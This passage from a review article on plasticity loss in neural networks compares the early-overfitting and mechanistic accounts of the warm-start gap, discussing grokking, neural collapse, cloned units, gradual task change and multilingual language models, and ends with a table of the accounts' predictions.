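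This is an overfitting model, since it has no dead units and no weight growth. But the damage lasts because the old images produce almost no gradient, an effect Ash and Adams had already measured in warm-started networks.

If memorised noise causes the generalisation gap, then preventing memorisation should remove it. Consistent with this, *Revisiting Warm-Start Training* finds no loss of generalisation under standard training schemes, which include data augmentation. Lee and colleagues found that augmentation brought warm-started networks close to fresh ones, but a gap remained. They were testing the harshest case, with a tenth of the data and half the labels random, and augmenting an image does not correct its label.

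Shin and colleagues' remedy shrinks weights selectively, depending on whether they point in a direction that the data still support, to forget noise and keep features. Han and colleagues tested it against several others after a warm start on a tenth of the data. It did best with a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, but worse than Han and colleagues' own method on the other two datasets. When data arrived in ten stages, accuracy dropped sharply after every application, so the remedy must also have erased some useful knowledge. It also left the loss unusually smooth for the incoming data. A method designed to forget noise therefore also changed curvature, which mechanistic explanations often use, so we cannot tell from its success which of the two effects mattered.

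### What grokking adds

Lyle and colleagues brought the two accounts closer together in a 2025 paper that starts from grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly does well on others too. They trained a small transformer for a million steps on a fifth of all possible sums modulo 117, where 100 + 30 gives 13. It usually fitted these sums within a thousand steps, but its answers to the others stayed wrong until, in some runs, it replaced its memorising features with ones that suited the arithmetic. They conjecture that a warm-started network has to make the same kind of replacement, except that it has to overwrite features learned from early data instead of random ones.

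Weight decay was known to encourage grokking, but it both shrinks the weights and raises the effective learning rate. To find out what starts the replacement, they varied the learning rate and weight decay in two sets of networks, and in one set they regularly rescaled the weights to keep their size constant. The rescaled networks generalised quickly and reliably, while the others needed strong weight decay to do so. Small weights were therefore unnecessary as long as the updates stayed large relative to the weights.

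They could also trigger the process deliberately. After several hundred thousand steps at a low learning rate, raising the rate to 0.01 changed the features and produced grokking, but raising it to 0.001 did neither.

Large updates were not always sufficient, since a network can evidently move from one poor set of features to another. When Lyle and colleagues added layer normalisation to the transformer, the rescaled networks failed completely, because the normalisation made the attention layer concentrate on too few inputs. They had to shrink the normalisation's scale factors as well.

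In the warm-start experiments, a high learning rate and weights of constant size made the final accuracy independent of the size of the first dataset. Lyle and colleagues also closed the warm-start gap by automatically raising the learning rate whenever a statistical test detected a sudden change in the loss. Removing either the detection or the limit on the weights made the results worse.

On this view, early overfitting determines which features are poor, and a low effective learning rate determines how long they last. Either may do little harm alone. In the networks whose weights could grow, accuracy depended on how much data the first phase had used, so weight growth hurt most when that phase had used little data. Neither account by itself would have predicted this interaction between weight growth and the amount of early data.

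The evidence from agents is more mixed. Rainbow agents with a low replay ratio did no better with several cycles of high and low learning rates than with one gradual decline, though they recovered faster from each rise in the learning rate than from a reset. DQN agents with a high replay ratio gained more from cycles, but their learning became unstable in some games, including Seaquest. Stopping the cycles after the first 40 million frames and then holding the rate constant gave large gains. Lyle and colleagues caution that changing features faster may make value divergence more likely.

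### A measure of fitting too closely

If early overfitting and internal damage are one process, it ought to be possible to measure the overfitting inside the network. Bonifazi, Chalas and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Understand Plasticity Through Neural Collapse?*, tried to do so. Neural collapse happens when training continues after a network already classifies all its examples correctly: the features of every picture in a class converge on a single point. This makes the classes easy to separate but discards whatever distinguishes one picture of a cat from another. Their main measure is

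$$\text{NC1} = \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W\,\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big)/C$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the variation of the last layer's features within classes, $\Sigma_B$ the variation between the class averages, $\Sigma_B^{\dagger}$ its (pseudo)inverse, and $C$ the number of classes. With a single feature and two classes centred on −1 and 1, the variation between classes is 1. If the variation within classes is 0.25, NC1 is 0.125. If it falls to 0.01, NC1 falls to 0.005, and the features are more collapsed.

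Bonifazi and colleagues warm-started an 18-layer network on half of CIFAR-10. During roughly the first 100 epochs of warm-up, greater collapse correlated closely with lower final test accuracy. After that, the correlation vanished, as collapse kept deepening while final accuracy fluctuated around a constant level. So collapse could explain at most how the damage begins.

They also intervened on collapse, which most studies of indicators don't do, by adding a term based on NC1 to the warm-up loss. The term was intended to reduce collapse, and test accuracy improved on both the half and the full dataset. But the formula in the paper adds 0.05 times NC1, and minimising that would encourage collapse, so it is unclear what the improvement shows. Shrink and perturb still gave better accuracy on the full dataset, and they concede that an ordinary weight penalty might have worked as well as the NC1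 term.

Greater collapse did not accompany lost trainability. Over 140 tasks with rearranged digits, the network became less collapsed as its training accuracy fell, with a correlation of −0.94, because a network that misclassifies many pictures cannot group them neatly by class. When Bonifazi and colleagues varied only the length of training on the first task, longer training produced more collapse and worse performance on the second task. Collapse correlated almost perfectly with training length, so training length could have caused both.

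### A trade-off between present and future learning

Joudaki and colleagues also attribute plasticity loss partly to neural collapse, but for a different reason. In their account, frozen units receive no gradient and cloned units all receive the same gradient, so gradient descent cannot leave either trap. Units can be clones without having identical weights, as long as the totals of certain groups of weights match.

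In one test of the theory, a small network was trained and then widened by duplicating its units, which kept the activations the same. With further training, the wide network followed the small one, and the extra units were useless. Neither plain gradient descent nor Adam could free the wide network from this trap, but gradient noise could. In a simple network, one step with noise of about 1 per cent of the gradient's size was enough to start the escape. A vision transformer also escaped but did not move far. Normalisation helped to prevent such traps but could not undo them.

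Why would an ordinary network end up there? Joudaki and colleagues look at the correlation $C_{ij}$ between the inputs to units $i$ and $j$. Under simplifying assumptions, passing those inputs through an activation function increases the layer's rank as long as

$$\Psi = \sum_{i\neq j} C_{ij}^2\,(1 - C_{ij}^2)$$

is above zero. A correlation of 0.5 contributes 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19, and a correlation of 0 or 1 contributes nothing. The rank can therefore settle only when every pair of units is either unrelated or identical (or exactly opposite). Neural collapse squeezes the features for ten classes into about nine directions. Several hundred units cannot all be unrelated in nine directions, so many of them have to become copies.

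On this theory, plasticity loss results from a trade-off rather than a fault. Compressing the features often makes a network generalise well on fixed data, but it would also leave the network with few features to learn from when the data change. Overfitting to early data and low feature rank would then be stages of the same process.

The supporting evidence from ordinary training is correlational. Training accuracy fell as dead or duplicate units accumulated across 40 five-class tasks from Tiny ImageNet, in four types of network. On another task, in which the target keeps changing, Joudaki and colleagues trained with plain gradient descent for the first half of 5 million examples, then switched to continual backpropagation. After the switch, the rank rose again and the loss fell. They leave open whether a network that has escaped can generalise as well as a fresh one.

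Joudaki and colleagues regard plasticity loss as feature learning "carried to an extreme", which seems to conflict with the work on grokking, where Lyle and colleagues want more feature learning. Both can be right about different networks, and raising the learning rate could help show which explanation applies. A higher rate should revive features that change too slowly, but it should not help frozen units, whose gradients are zero, or cloned units, which receive identical updates and so stay identical. Only noise or new weights would help those. The networks that Igl and colleagues damaged with poor early data used more feature directions than healthy ones, which suggests that they were not in a low-rank trap. This is one reason to think that the plasticity loss from warm starts is mostly due to features that change too slowly.

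### Gradual change and language models

Two studies from 2026 cast doubt on whether either account is complete. In one, Liu and Mou found that changing tasks gradually protected both trainability and generalisation. When tasks changed suddenly, a four-layer network trained on randomly labelled digits fell from perfect training accuracy to chance level after 50 tasks. Moving between tasks in steps of 2 per cent kept accuracy nearly perfect, while steps of 50 per cent helped only somewhat. When a small language model had to learn a series of ciphers, its score on unseen text fell to 20 per cent after 50 sudden changes, and gradual change largely prevented this.

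So the two failures can share a trigger. But Berariu and colleagues found that moving smoothly from half the data to all of it did not remove the warm-start gap. Liu and Mou's mathematical argument may explain both results. They show that if the loss changes in small enough steps, gradient descent remains in the same valley and reaches the minimum that corresponds to the old one. This helps if the old minimum was good, but a network that has memorised a small first sample starts in a poor valley, and gradual change keeps it there.

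Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues observed a different pattern in their multilingual language models. Most of them at first learned Vietnamese faster as training went on, because experience with other languages helped, and only later slowed down. The largest, with 314 million weights outside the vocabulary table, improved by more than 1.5 per cent on its first-cycle result before it began to decline. They estimated when each model's decline started and fitted the rule

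$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \cdot P^{0.8269}$$

where $T$ is the number of five-billion-token tasks and $P$ the number of weights. Doubling the size of a model delays the decline by about 77 per cent. For a model with a billion weights, the rule gives 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This agrees fairly well with an earlier report that models of that size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pre-training, although that training data did not change.

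Early overfitting does not explain this pattern well. Training on the first languages helped, the harm came late, and each Vietnamese test used its text about once, which left little room for memorising it. The usual indicators were also poor guides to how well the models learned. Average weight size fell for twelve cycles in the 106-million-weight model while learning got worse, and rose for the first seven cycles in the 53-million-weight model while learning improved. In a 12-million-weight model, the share of dormant units stopped rising but learning kept getting worse.

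Smaller datasets can still produce something closer to early overfitting. Han and colleagues pre-trained a language model with about 100 million weights on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and then continued on a mixture of the old text and web pages. The longer the first phase ran past the point of lowest validation loss, the worse the model did afterwards. Even so, continuing from the pre-trained weights worked better than restarting from random ones, with the old text available in both cases. The benefit of the first phase therefore outweighed the loss of plasticity. That balance probably depends on how much training follows. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* found that starting a larger model from a smaller trained one helped most with short training budgets, and that the advantage shrank as the budget grew.

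### Where the predictions differ

Resets and distillation into a fresh network cannot distinguish between the accounts, because both accounts predict that new weights will help. Feature normalisation is a more informative test because it does not change the early data. Experiments in which the early data is irrelevant to the later task are also more informative.

Lee and colleagues tested Hare & Tortoise, a remedy that uses no fresh weights. It keeps two copies of a network. The "hare" trains normally, and the "tortoise" is a slow running average of the hare's weights. Every ten epochs, the hare restarts from the tortoise. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this method outperformed ordinary warm starts, fresh networks, and self-distillation, which penalises a network for departing from its own averaged predictions. On Tiny ImageNet, where the warm start did the most damage, re-initialising worked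 better. Neither account implies that a network should be able to recover by returning to an average of its own recent weights, so some of the damage must be easier to reverse than both accounts suggest.

The table compares early overfitting, including the legacy-feature version, with the mechanistic accounts taken together.

| Test | Early overfitting predicts | Mechanistic accounts predict | What happened |
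|---|---|---|---|
| Resets | Help, if they reach the layers with the old features | Help, if they reach the damaged layers | Both held in many agents and classifiers. Resetting only the last layer failed for Juliani and Ash, and a full reset failed in the language model of Han and colleagues |
| Distillation into a fresh network | Restores generalisation, because the student does not inherit the old features | Helps, because the student starts with undamaged weights | Both held. Igl and colleagues' students matched a network that had trained on unaltered data |
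| Irrelevant early data | Little harm; half-useful data do more | Harm depends on the state of the weights, not on relevance | Mixed. Half-useful data did the most harm to test accuracy on CIFAR-10, but repeated random labels destroyed trainability |
| Feature normalisation | Little effect, because the early data are the same | Learning recovers | The mechanistic prediction held for Hussing and colleagues' over-trained agents. In Juliani and Ash's agents, layer normalisation restored training reward but not reliably test reward |
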